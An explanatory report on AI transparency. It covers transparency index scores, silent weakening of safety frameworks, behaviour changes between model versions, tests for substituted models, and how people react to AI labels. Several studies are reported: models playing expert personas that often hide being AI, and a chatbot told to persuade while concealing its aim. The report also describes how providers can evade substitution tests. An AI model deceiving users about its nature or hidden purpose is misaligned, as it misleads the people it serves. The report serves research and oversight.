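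The entries on model changes may matter most to the software company behind the insurer's chatbot. All 13 companies publish a change log, but at least six, including Amazon and Meta, don't explain how they number and retire versions. A developer also earns a point for disclosing whether the model it serves to customers is a compressed copy. Black-box testers would like to know this too.

The four companies that sell their models mainly to businesses averaged 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies about 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask developers to disclose more, since a company that builds on a model takes on some of its risks. That is plausible, but all four business sellers also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score. Only two of the seven mixed sellers, Google and OpenAI, did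 so, and those two averaged 38. Having business customers evidently isn't enough to make a developer open, since Amazon, one of the four business sellers, scored 39. The gap comes from the other three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a high score either. IBM and AI21 Labs released theirs and scored highly, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are much better known, averaged 30.

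### Why the average fell in 2025

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a paper from November, cites the 17-point fall as evidence that companies have not become more transparent. It relies on the 2025 edition, which is still the latest. But the average covers different companies each year, so it can fall even if no company changes. Nine companies appear in both editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Wrote its own report in 2025 |
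|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |

Together these nine companies lost between 47 and 55 points, an average of 5 to 6 each. The rest of the 17-point fall, about two-thirds of it, comes from changes in which companies were scored. The nine averaged about 55 in 2024, so the five companies that later dropped out must have averaged around 63. Losing them lowered the overall average by about 3 points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and lowered it by another 8 or 9.

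Some of the remaining 5 to 6 points reflect changes in the indicators rather than information that companies withdrew. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition. In 2025 only nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for, so a company that published the same text in both years could lose the point.

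The way the researchers collected information changed too. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. In a report, a company can disclose things it has never published, which the researchers can't find by searching. The average score of the seven companies that wrote reports in both years fell by only 1 or 2 points, because the gains at IBM and Writer almost cancelled out the losses at the other five.

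Some companies began disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy it used for training. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but not on Llama 4. Mistral became less transparent for a different reason. Its main model in 2024 had open weights, but its main model in 2025 did not. A customer who still runs the older model has lost no information, but one who wants Mistral's best model now gets less.

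Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 74 per cent of companies agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. Those that refused in 2025 included Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

The evidence indicates that Meta and Mistral became much less open, OpenAI became less open by a smaller amount, and IBM and Writer became more open. It doesn't show that the typical developer became 17 points less open. A fairer test would apply the same questions to successive models from the same company. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) is designed for this comparison and applies 24 of the 2025 indicators to 41 entries from 17 model families. It covers only the first and largest stage of training, so it can't show whether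 developers publish less about safety tests or changes to a live service.

### What the points reward

EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, criticized the first edition soon after it appeared. It argued that the researchers had confused models with hosted services. A team makes a model once and can release it for download, while a company runs a hosted service, often with several models and filters, under terms it can change. EleutherAI counted more than ten indicators that make no sense for a model released for research. The makers of BLOOM-Z, an open research model, lost points for not reporting how many people it affected, although they could not know who had downloaded it.

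EleutherAI also objected that the index counted good corporate behaviour as transparency. A developer could earn points for writing about the harms its model might cause. EleutherAI compared this to a gun company handing out leaflets about firearm injuries, which may be useful but doesn't make the company more transparent. By EleutherAI's count, releasing a model's weights and training data was worth only 3 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model. The critics had a stake in the matter, because they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had.

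The index's authors replied, in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, that releasing weights helped a developer on six indicators. EleutherAI answered that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points even though OpenAI had not released its weights. The authors also said they would award points to developers who stated that they did not store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in writing everything that someone might suspect them of.

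The 2025 edition deals with part of this. It leaves out universities and nonprofits, whose practices differ from companies'. A company can now earn a point by naming the outside party that holds the missing information, and the researchers count its tests as repeatable only if it publishes the code and prompts. Wan and colleagues also distinguish transparency (public access to information) from openness (public access to at least the model weights).

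On the main point, however, they moved further in the direction EleutherAI disliked. They describe the index as a measure of companies and added indicators on organisation charts, future plans and whistleblower protection. Open weights still earn one point. In effect, they accepted EleutherAI's description of what the index measures but not its view that this was a mistake.

They were probably right about what a buyer needs. The insurer rents a service, so it needs to know about change logs and how long the supplier keeps its customers' questions. Even EleutherAI calls such information extremely useful to consumers. Its criticism of the total score is harder to answer, because an organisation chart counts for as much as a report on whether the model had seen the test questions in training. Two companies with 40 points may therefore have published different things. A buyer would do better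 to choose the ten indicators that matter for its own product and ignore the rest.

EleutherAI also predicted that companies would treat the indicators as a checklist and hire people to fill it in. IBM, which scored 95 points, partly fits that prediction, since almost all its disclosures follow the format of the examples that the researchers had sent to companies. But working through the checklist also led IBM to publish useful information of a kind that other companies' customers would like to have. It was the only company to name its sources of licensed data, and one of two to say what its model had cost to build (about $10 million).

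### Grades for safety, and promises that change

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how they manage risk, which is closer to what EleutherAI called corporate responsibility. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies in up to six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

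Experts can notice that a long document contains little of value, which a yes-or-no indicator may miss. But the institute let each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator, and it doesn't publish individual grades, so a reader can't work out why a company got a C. The grades also mix disclosure with opinion. The indicators for "information sharing" include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, which a completely open company could disagree with.

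The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are truthful. This weakness affects every score based on documents. Graders see only what companies publish, whereas METR's staff also saw what Anthropic had left out of its public risk report.

A score also goes out of date when a company rewrites the document. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 12 developers' published safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 of their revisions and checked whether each developer's own account of a revision described what had changed.

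Suppose a framework promises outside testing before every release, and the new version promises it only "where appropriate". If the developer's announcement mentions the weaker promise, Zhu counts the change as announced. If the announcement mentions only that "testing commitments have been updated", he counts it as partly announced, and if it doesn't mention testing at all, as silent. For eight revisions the developer had published some account for Zhu to check, and they contained 392 significant changes:

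| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 140 | 36% |
| Partly announced | 134 | 34% |
| Silent | 118 | 30% |

His headline figure of 64 per cent combines the last two rows. If a vague mention counts as enough, the figure is 30 per cent. In one case, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling in the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous level of acceleration. The new version dropped the reference to doubling, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

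Across all 12 revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments. By the stricter count, they did not clearly announce 70 per cent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. Zhu doesn't infer that developers meant to hide anything, because people writing announcements may be keener to describe what is new.

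Claude models did much of the sorting, and the only human who checked it was Zhu, who had designed the categories. Using Claude could bias the results, because the study includes documents from Claude's developer, Anthropic. Two other Claude models re-sorted a sample of 50 items and produced somewhat lower figures but the same general pattern. Without a check by a second person, the exact percentages are less certain than the finding that many changes go unannounced.

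California requires a large developer that significantly changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require a list of changes. Illinois audits check whether a developer follows its own framework, so an auditor who reads only the current version would judge the developer against a weakened promise without seeing that it had been weakened. Publishing a marked-up copy that shows every deletion and addition would solve most of this problem with little effort. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

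### When answers change between versions

Outsiders can test how a company's service behaves without relying on its documents. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on the same tasks. In the result that attracted most attention, reported in the first version of the paper, the March version of GPT-4 recognised 97.6 per cent of the prime numbers in the test and the June version only 2.4 per cent. Many people took this as proof that the model had become much less capable.

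Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that every number in the test was prime. A model could therefore score 100 per cent by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without doing any arithmetic. They argued that the test had found a change in behaviour (what a model tends to do), which differs from a change in ability (what it can do when asked in the right way).

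Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 per cent to 51 per cent, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. The researchers attributed the drop partly to the June version's failure to work through problems step by step when told to. The objection to the original figures was right, but accuracy still fell sharply in the corrected test. That test can't show whether the June version had lost the ability or had just stopped using it, because a different prompt might have restored the accuracy.

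In a test of computer code, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without any editing fell from 52 per cent to 10 per cent in the June version. That version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which made the programs fail. When the researchers removed the marks, 70 per cent of the June programs ran. The model had probably become better at programming, but most of its programs would have failed for a company whose software ran its answers directly.

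A model's behaviour often matters most to a business that builds on it. If the insurer's chatbot began to answer every question with three paragraphs of general advice, it might still be able to give the 30-day limit, but the policyholder might never reach it. The software company could repeat the same set of questions before adopting a new version, as long as the correct answer is yes for some and no for others. A chatbot that told everyone they weren't covered would get full marks on a test that asked only about trips longer than 30 days.

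### Checking for a substituted model

Customers could tell GPT-4's two versions apart because they had different names. It is harder to find out whether a service runs the model it advertises. Many companies sell access to the same open models. They can save money by running a smaller model or by rounding the weights to use less memory (quantisation), and the customer still sees the same model name.

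Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. A language model's answers vary, so one odd answer proves nothing. But if two services run the same model with the same settings, each possible answer should come up about equally often in both. A simplified version of their test works like this:

1. The tester downloads the published weights and asks that model to name a common cause of house fires in one word. Out of ten answers, eight are "cooking" and two are "wiring".
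2. The tester puts the same question to the paid service ten times, with the same settings. Two answers are "cooking" and eight are "wiring".
3. The tester compares answers in pairs. Among the downloaded model's ten answers there are 45 pairs, and 29 of them match, a share of 0.644. The share within the service's answers is also 0.644. Of the 100 pairs that take one answer from each group, 32 match, a share of 0.32.
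4. The tester adds the two shares within groups and subtracts twice the share between groups. This gives 0.644 + 0.644 − 0.64, or about 0.65. Two groups with the same mix of answers would score close to zero.
5. To see whether luck could explain the 0.65, the tester puts all 20 answers in one pile and deals them into two groups of ten in every possible way. There are 184,756 ways, and 4,252 of them give a score at least as high. That is 2.3 per cent.

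If both sets of answers came from the same model, a gap this large would appear by chance only about once in 43 tests. Testers commonly use a threshold of one in 20, so this service would fail. Real tests have longer answers and many more questions, so a computer tries only a random sample of the possible groupings. Gao and colleagues also compare answers position by position, so that two nearly identical answers count as a partial match.

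Researchers tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. If one in 20 services running the published weights failed by chance, that would explain only one or two of the 11 failures. In trials with models the researchers had deliberately altered, the test detected the typical alteration about 77 per cent of the time with around ten answers per question, so some of the 20 services that passed may also have differed.

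A service can fail the test for reasons other than fraud. It might run a rounded copy of the right model, put extra text in front of each question or have a software fault. Some of these differences would hardly matter to the insurer, while others could make the chatbot worse at reading a booklet. The tester would have to ask the company for the cause and again rely on its answer.

A dishonest provider could also make substitution hard to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of test against providers that rounded the weights, substituted a cheaper model only some of the time or recognised well-known test questions. Tests based on text alone were weak against subtle or adaptive cheating. With the house-fire question, for example, if the provider uses the cheaper model for one request in five, the share of "cooking" answers falls only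 from 80 to 68 per cent, and ten answers are far too few to detect that drop. Tests that use the model's exact probabilities work better, but many services don't reveal them. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can certify which model is running, much like the attested training that Zingg and colleagues discuss.

The insurer would also have trouble using the test, because it needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and only the developer has one if the weights are closed. Even with an open model, the software company's system prompt and search program would change the chatbot's answers, so a simple comparison would always show a mismatch. The software company could test the model it rents before adding those parts. The insurer could use the same arithmetic to compare the chatbot's answers this month with last month's. That would reveal a change, but not whether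 the model, the prompt or a booklet had caused it.

### Warnings that disappeared

Comparing models over time can also reveal changes that benchmarks miss. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They also asked models that accept images to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They counted how often the answers included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model can't replace a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to just under 1 per cent in 2025 for text questions, and from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to about 1 per cent in 2025 for images.

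Changes to the list of models tested can't explain much of this fall, although a changed list did lower the transparency index's average. The average was 1 per cent in 2025, so hardly any model tested that year could still have been giving warnings regularly. The study does not show why the warnings disappeared. Developers may have removed them because users found them annoying, or training on human ratings that favour confident answers may have reduced them as a side effect. Tests of a model's answers also miss some of what a customer may see, such as a permanent warning printed underneath the chat window.

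An answer can be correct without a disclaimer, and people may learn to skip a warning that a chatbot adds to everything. But the change affected many products at once, and a company that built a health service on one of these models might have assumed that the warnings would continue. The home insurer could make the same mistake. If an earlier model always ended its answers with "please check your policy documents" and the new one doesn't, the policyholder loses a reminder that might have led her to check her booklet, although the answer's accuracy score stays the same.

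Researchers can similarly test whether a chatbot admits to being AI, which EU law has required providers to make clear since August 2026. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 open models by telling them to play professionals and asking about their expertise. Depending on the model, they disclosed that they were AI in 2.8 to 73.6 per cent of trials. Disclosure also varied by role. On the first question, models disclosed it 30.8 per cent of the time when playing a financial adviser, but only 3.5 per cent when playing a neurosurgeon.

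Larger models weren't reliably more honest about being AI. One with 14 billion weights disclosed it in 61.4 per cent of trials, and one with 70 billion in 4.1 per cent. The test gave bare models a role that invited them to pretend, so it doesn't show how often real customer-service chatbots mislead people. But if the insurer calls its chatbot "Hanna, your claims expert", someone should ask it where it trained to check whether it discloses that it is an AI, and repeat the question whenever the model changes.

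### Tracing a change to its cause

Suppose the insurer asks its chatbot the same 100 questions about empty houses every Monday. Usually two answers are wrong, but one week 15 are. The developer's change log shows no new model that week. The log might be incomplete, or the cause might be something it doesn't cover, such as a change to the software company's system prompt or the insurer's booklets.

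Asking more questions of the same kind would measure the problem more precisely but wouldn't reveal the cause. To find that, the software company would have to change one part at a time. It could run the 100 questions with last week's booklets and this week's prompt, then with this week's booklets and last week's prompt. If restoring the old booklets brings the errors back down to two, the new booklets are at least part of the cause. If neither change helps, the company could try both together and then a different version of the model. The insurer can't do this from the chat window, so its contract would have to require the software company to keep the old versions and run the comparison.

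## How customers and users respond to disclosure and labels

A policyholder who uses an insurer's chatbot sees a notice that it is AI, perhaps a certification body's logo, and then the answer. She is not going to test the chatbot regularly herself. Researchers have studied how people react to such notices and logos, and those reactions affect how much companies are willing to disclose.

### When a sales caller turns out to be a machine

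Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive highly structured sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a machine cut the purchase rate by 79.7 per cent. At that rate, if 10 in 100 customers would buy without this disclosure, about 2 in 100 would buy with it.

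Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although chatbots had performed as well as proficient workers when customers didn't know. Disclosure did less harm when customers had experience of AI, and when it came late in the conversation. A European company couldn't safely rely on late disclosure today, because the EU's chatbot rule calls for a notice at the start.

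Luo and colleagues attribute the loss to prejudice against machines, since the chatbots were objectively competent. But a sale shows only that the caller was persuasive. Some customers who declined may have missed a good product, while others may have avoided one they didn't need.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found across 13 experiments that people and organisations that disclosed using AI for their work were consistently trusted less than those that didn't. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives some of the effect sizes: students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI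 accurate, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann argue that people see work done with AI as less legitimate.

This affects the insurer's clerks as well as its chatbot. The EU rule doesn't require clerks to tell customers that they drafted a letter with AI, and a clerk who does will probably lose some of the customer's trust, even if AI made the letter clearer.

The effect isn't universal. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* combined a field experiment on social media with a survey experiment and found that disclosing ChatGPT's involvement had a positive effect on consumers. Schilke and Reimann also tested advertisements, so the type of work can't fully explain the difference. But their participants were judging a firm as investors, which may require more trust than reading an advert.

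### Why sellers stay silent, and what a duty changes

Suppose two insurers sell home cover through chatbots that phone people, and each sells 10 policies per 100 calls if neither discloses that the caller is a chatbot. If one starts disclosing this, the 2019 result suggests that it will sell about 2 per 100 calls, while its rival still sells 10. Neither has a commercial reason to disclose first, even if the managers of both would prefer to be honest.

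*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews the economic argument that sellers who can prove their quality at no cost should end up disclosing it. Suppose three chatbots give wrong answers 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the time, and the maker of the best one publishes its error rate. Buyers then expect the other two to average 7.5 per cent, so the second company gains by publishing too, and buyers can infer that the third company's chatbot is the worst. In practice, this "unravelling" often stops early because sellers choose flattering figures or make bad ones hard to find. For example, the third company could publish a 1 per cent error rate from a test full of easy questions.

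Unravelling may not even start when the undisclosed fact is that the caller is a machine. Human callers don't announce that they are human, so customers have no particular reason to treat silence as a sign of a chatbot.

Requiring all sellers to disclose their chatbots removes the advantage of staying silent, provided someone enforces the rule. Both insurers now sell 2 policies per 100 calls, and neither loses business to a rival that doesn't disclose. They could still lose business to an insurer with human callers. Suppose a chatbot call costs €1 and a call by a proficient worker costs €4. Before the rule, the chatbot costs €10 per sale and the worker €40. Afterwards, the chatbot costs €50 per sale and the worker still costs €40, so the insurers have a reason to hire people.

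Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing the use of AI reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a legal duty doesn't remove the loss. They found a larger loss when a third party exposed the use of AI. Suppose a company loses 20 points of trust if it discloses and 30 if it is exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below two in three. Inspections raise that chance, and fines add a financial cost to being caught.

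### What a notice adds when people already know

Disclosure had a large effect in 2019 partly because customers could mistake the caller for a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a notice with a current chatbot in late July 2026, a week before the EU notice became compulsory (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They asked 1,500 UK adults to discuss one of 60 policy issues with the chatbot, which was instructed to argue for one side using facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

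Some participants saw no notice, and others saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its aim. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
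| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label alone made practically no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw only the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it. But they learned almost nothing new from it, because 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to AI.

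Showing people the chatbot's instructions roughly halved its influence. It also made them think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and support stronger penalties against it, so a campaign has little reason to publish its instructions voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that such a disclosure could itself be misleading, because it depends on what the deployer reports, and they argue that it should be binding and open to audit.

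People who are less persuaded don't necessarily judge better, because some of the chatbot's arguments may have been good reasons to change their minds. The measured shift in support doesn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Participants also had to complete two rounds of conversation, whereas a real customer can leave on reading the notice, so a label could drive customers away even if it has no effect on those who stay.

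The insurer's chatbot could also have a purpose that customers would like to know about, even though it isn't campaigning for a policy. A software company that earns a bonus for resolved queries might instruct the chatbot to talk people out of calling a human agent. The EU notice wouldn't reveal that instruction.

### Accuracy or an explanation

Customers might also want to know how a system reached its answer. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of this question with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 people rated how important it was for AI to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", in 20 uses. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. In a later study, the researchers varied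 the details of five uses, including reviewing insurance claims. People wanted explanations more when the stakes were high or when the system was allocating something scarce.

The researchers then asked participants to move a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In two studies, with 112 and 1,344 participants, people leaned mildly towards accuracy overall, and slightly more so when the stakes were high. The average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people probably leaned towards explainability.

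The slider also favoured accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless even if it explains itself well. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition, which emphasised mistakes, may have inflated the preference for accuracy.

People who had more time to think gave more mixed answers about whether accuracy or explanations matter more in AI decisions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries of 18 people, each of which met for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare. In the other scenarios, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because people can learn from them.

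These choices indicate what the public might accept from a system whose accuracy is already known. They don't predict customers' behavior well, and Nussberger and colleagues deliberately studied attitudes instead of real choices. In an earlier experiment they cite, people knew that an AI recommended jokes better than humans did, but avoided it because it seemed opaque.

Real customers also rarely know how accurate a service is, so they can't make the choice that the slider offered. The slider also leaves out the use of explanations to check whether an answer is accurate. If the chatbot had shown the policyholder that the 60 days came from last year's booklet, she could have checked the current one.

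Public tolerance of unexplained systems can also shield the people who run them from blame. Nussberger and colleagues describe a plan for distributing Covid-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

### Whether a label raises trust

Customers who can't judge a system themselves may rely on someone who has examined it. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested the Swiss Digital Trust Label, which a company can get after an outside audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The 302 participants, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender, read about imaginary AI systems and rated their trust in them from 0 to 100. They then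 rated the same systems again, assuming each had the label.

After participants saw the label, their average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis and loan approval, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses, such as music recommendations. No comparison group rated their trust twice without seeing the label, so some of the rise could come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

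Better performance also can't explain the extra trust, because nothing else in the descriptions had changed. In separate interviews with 12 people, some pointed out that the label didn't measure accuracy and could lead to "blind trust". Only 2 of the 12 understood "fair user interaction" as the label defined it.

A later experiment compared separate groups and found a much smaller effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest some of it. One group had an AI adviser with no assurance, another had one with a certificate, and a third had one with a formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified for every possible input. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

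| Adviser | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Feeling of understanding the adviser, from 1 to 5 | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| AI with a certificate | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| AI with a mathematical proof | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Human with a certificate | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

The differences in trust and investment between the three AI advisers were small enough to be due to chance. The proof made people feel they understood the adviser better, although few bank customers could follow such a proof. Tausch and colleagues then told participants that the investment had either gained 10 per cent a year for five years or lost 3 per cent a year, which changed their trust far more than the certificate or the proof had. Returns over a single five-year period depend heavily on the market, so people gave the most weight to a rather poor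 indicator of the adviser's quality.

The wording may partly explain the contrast with the Swiss study. Tausch and colleagues told the group with the certificate that it did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. An honest supplier would have to add a similar warning to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because it covers only how a company manages AI.

Who issues the label also matters. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the issuer. Participants most wanted mathematical verification, although seals for it were the ones they understood least. An insurer that displays an unknown auditor's logo may therefore gain little from it, however thorough the audit was.

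A company can call its chatbot "trustworthy" for free and without an audit, and the word alone can have some effect on how people see a technology. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judged three scenarios involving cars. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change their judgements of the scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

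A certificate can also make a later failure more damaging to trust. According to OwnYourAI's summary of *Certified But Imperfect*, a 2026 paper by Wischnewski and three colleagues, unreliable performance reduced trust more when the system had a certificate, because people had expected more of it. This gives suppliers a reason to make sure certified products work, but it protects customers only if they notice the failure.

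### Scores that separate good systems from bad

Erlei and colleagues tested information that gave people a way to tell reliable AI systems from unreliable ones, which the labels in the experiments above did not. Their participants made decisions over ten rounds, for example about whether a hotel review was deceptive, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were poor.

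Participants without any information about quality used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Those who saw an accuracy score for each system didn't use AI more often, but they avoided many of the poor systems, and their results improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. The benefit shrank when most of the systems were poor.

Another group also saw a score for data quality, which showed how well a system would perform on new cases. These people avoided the poor systems but were too cautious with the good ones. They handed the good systems only about 58 per cent of their decisions, although those systems were right 90 per cent of the time. As a result, they earned about 20 per cent less than if they had handed over every decision.

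A single accuracy figure would therefore probably help the insurer choose a supplier, even if it left a lot out. But the scores in the experiment were genuine, and all the systems faced the same kind of task. To get comparable figures from real suppliers, the insurer would have to have all their systems answer the same questions about empty houses.

### What the people who build these systems want

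Interviews let people describe what information they would find useful, whereas participants in an experiment can react only to the information they get. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide up a task and pass work to one another. The sample is too small and narrow to show how common any opinion is, but the study shows why a demand for "transparency" can mean such different things.

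The interviewees wanted developers to have logs detailed enough to show what each agent knew when it made a decision. Several preferred to give users a short account of the system's purpose and limits. One remarked that products come with a list of what they can do but "very rarely" with a list of what they can't. Those who worked with compliance rules cared more about tracing how a system had used data. A full log could help the developer and the auditor but be useless to the policyholder, who would have been helped more by a warning that the chatbot was unreliable on long absences.

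One interviewee described the "catch-22" of the paper's title, in which companies need transparency to rely on a system in the long run but mainly want proof that it works before they adopt it. Another said people usually don't care about transparency "until it is relevant for them". The policyholder had no interest in the chatbot's logs until the insurer rejected her claim. If the software company had started keeping logs only when a customer asked, it would have had none to show her.

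People who have to check a system's work ask for transparency in advance. Halstead, Green and colleagues (2025), in *From keywords to semantics*, held focus groups with 27 people who use research data. The participants expected language models to speed up the search for datasets, but not enough to give up their current tools. Features that made the search more transparent could change their minds, though they still wanted to see a page of results and choose for themselves. This is compatible with the finding that admitting to AI use lowers trust, because a results page lets people check the work and a bare admission doesn't. These were opinions from one-hour discussions, and the participants might have behaved differently with a finished product.

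### Measured and perceived trustworthiness

How much people trust a system may not match how well it does in tests. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (Coscia, Duwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence of this gap and describes an attempt to help a group of specialists deal with it. The specialists were building a digital textbook with a language model, and they worked with the researchers to choose 20 measures of trustworthiness. When the specialists could see where an answer did badly on these measures, they agreed more often about which of two answers was better and noticed risks they had previously missed.

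The specialists' agreement doesn't prove they were right, since people who rely on the same flawed measure can all prefer the worse answer. Coscia and colleagues also found that the measures couldn't replace the specialists' judgement, because some measures gave opposite results.

The policyholder had neither the measures nor the expertise. If the insurer had asked her to rate the chatbot, she might have given it five stars on the day it told her 60 days and would probably have given it one after the insurer rejected her claim, even though its error rate could have been the same on both days.

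## How performance scores shape what is built and sold

A five-star rating from the policyholder would have improved the software company's figures. Critics argue that such figures draw attention away from how a service works and who is responsible for it, but this is hard to prove. If an insurer stopped reading chat logs in the same month that its resolution rate rose, the reason could be a budget cut rather than the higher rate. Better evidence would be a case in which someone dropped a concern, or skipped a check they could have made, because the score was good.

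### What researchers praise in their own work

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined what machine learning researchers consider good work. They took the 100 most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in total, and recorded every property the papers presented as desirable. They also noted whether each paper connected its work to a need in society or mentioned possible harm.

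| Feature | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Values performance | 96% |
| Values generalisation (working well beyond the original data) | 89% |
| Values quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Values efficiency | 84% |
| Values novelty | 77% |
| Mentions no societal need or impact | 68% |
| Makes no reference to possible negative impacts | 98% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Pairs of coders agreed only moderately on a paper's values after correcting for chance, so different readers might have coded some sentences differently. That matters little for figures as high as 96 and 98 per cent.

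The counts show what influential researchers wrote about before chatbots became a mass product, but not that a focus on performance displaced other topics. A short paper on a faster training method may never have had room to discuss harm, and the study has no comparison group of papers that put less emphasis on performance. The link to commercial products is also indirect. The share of papers with at least one company author rose from 24 per cent in 2008–09 to 55 per cent in 2018–19, so researchers could have carried these habits into companies, but nobody tracked whether they did.

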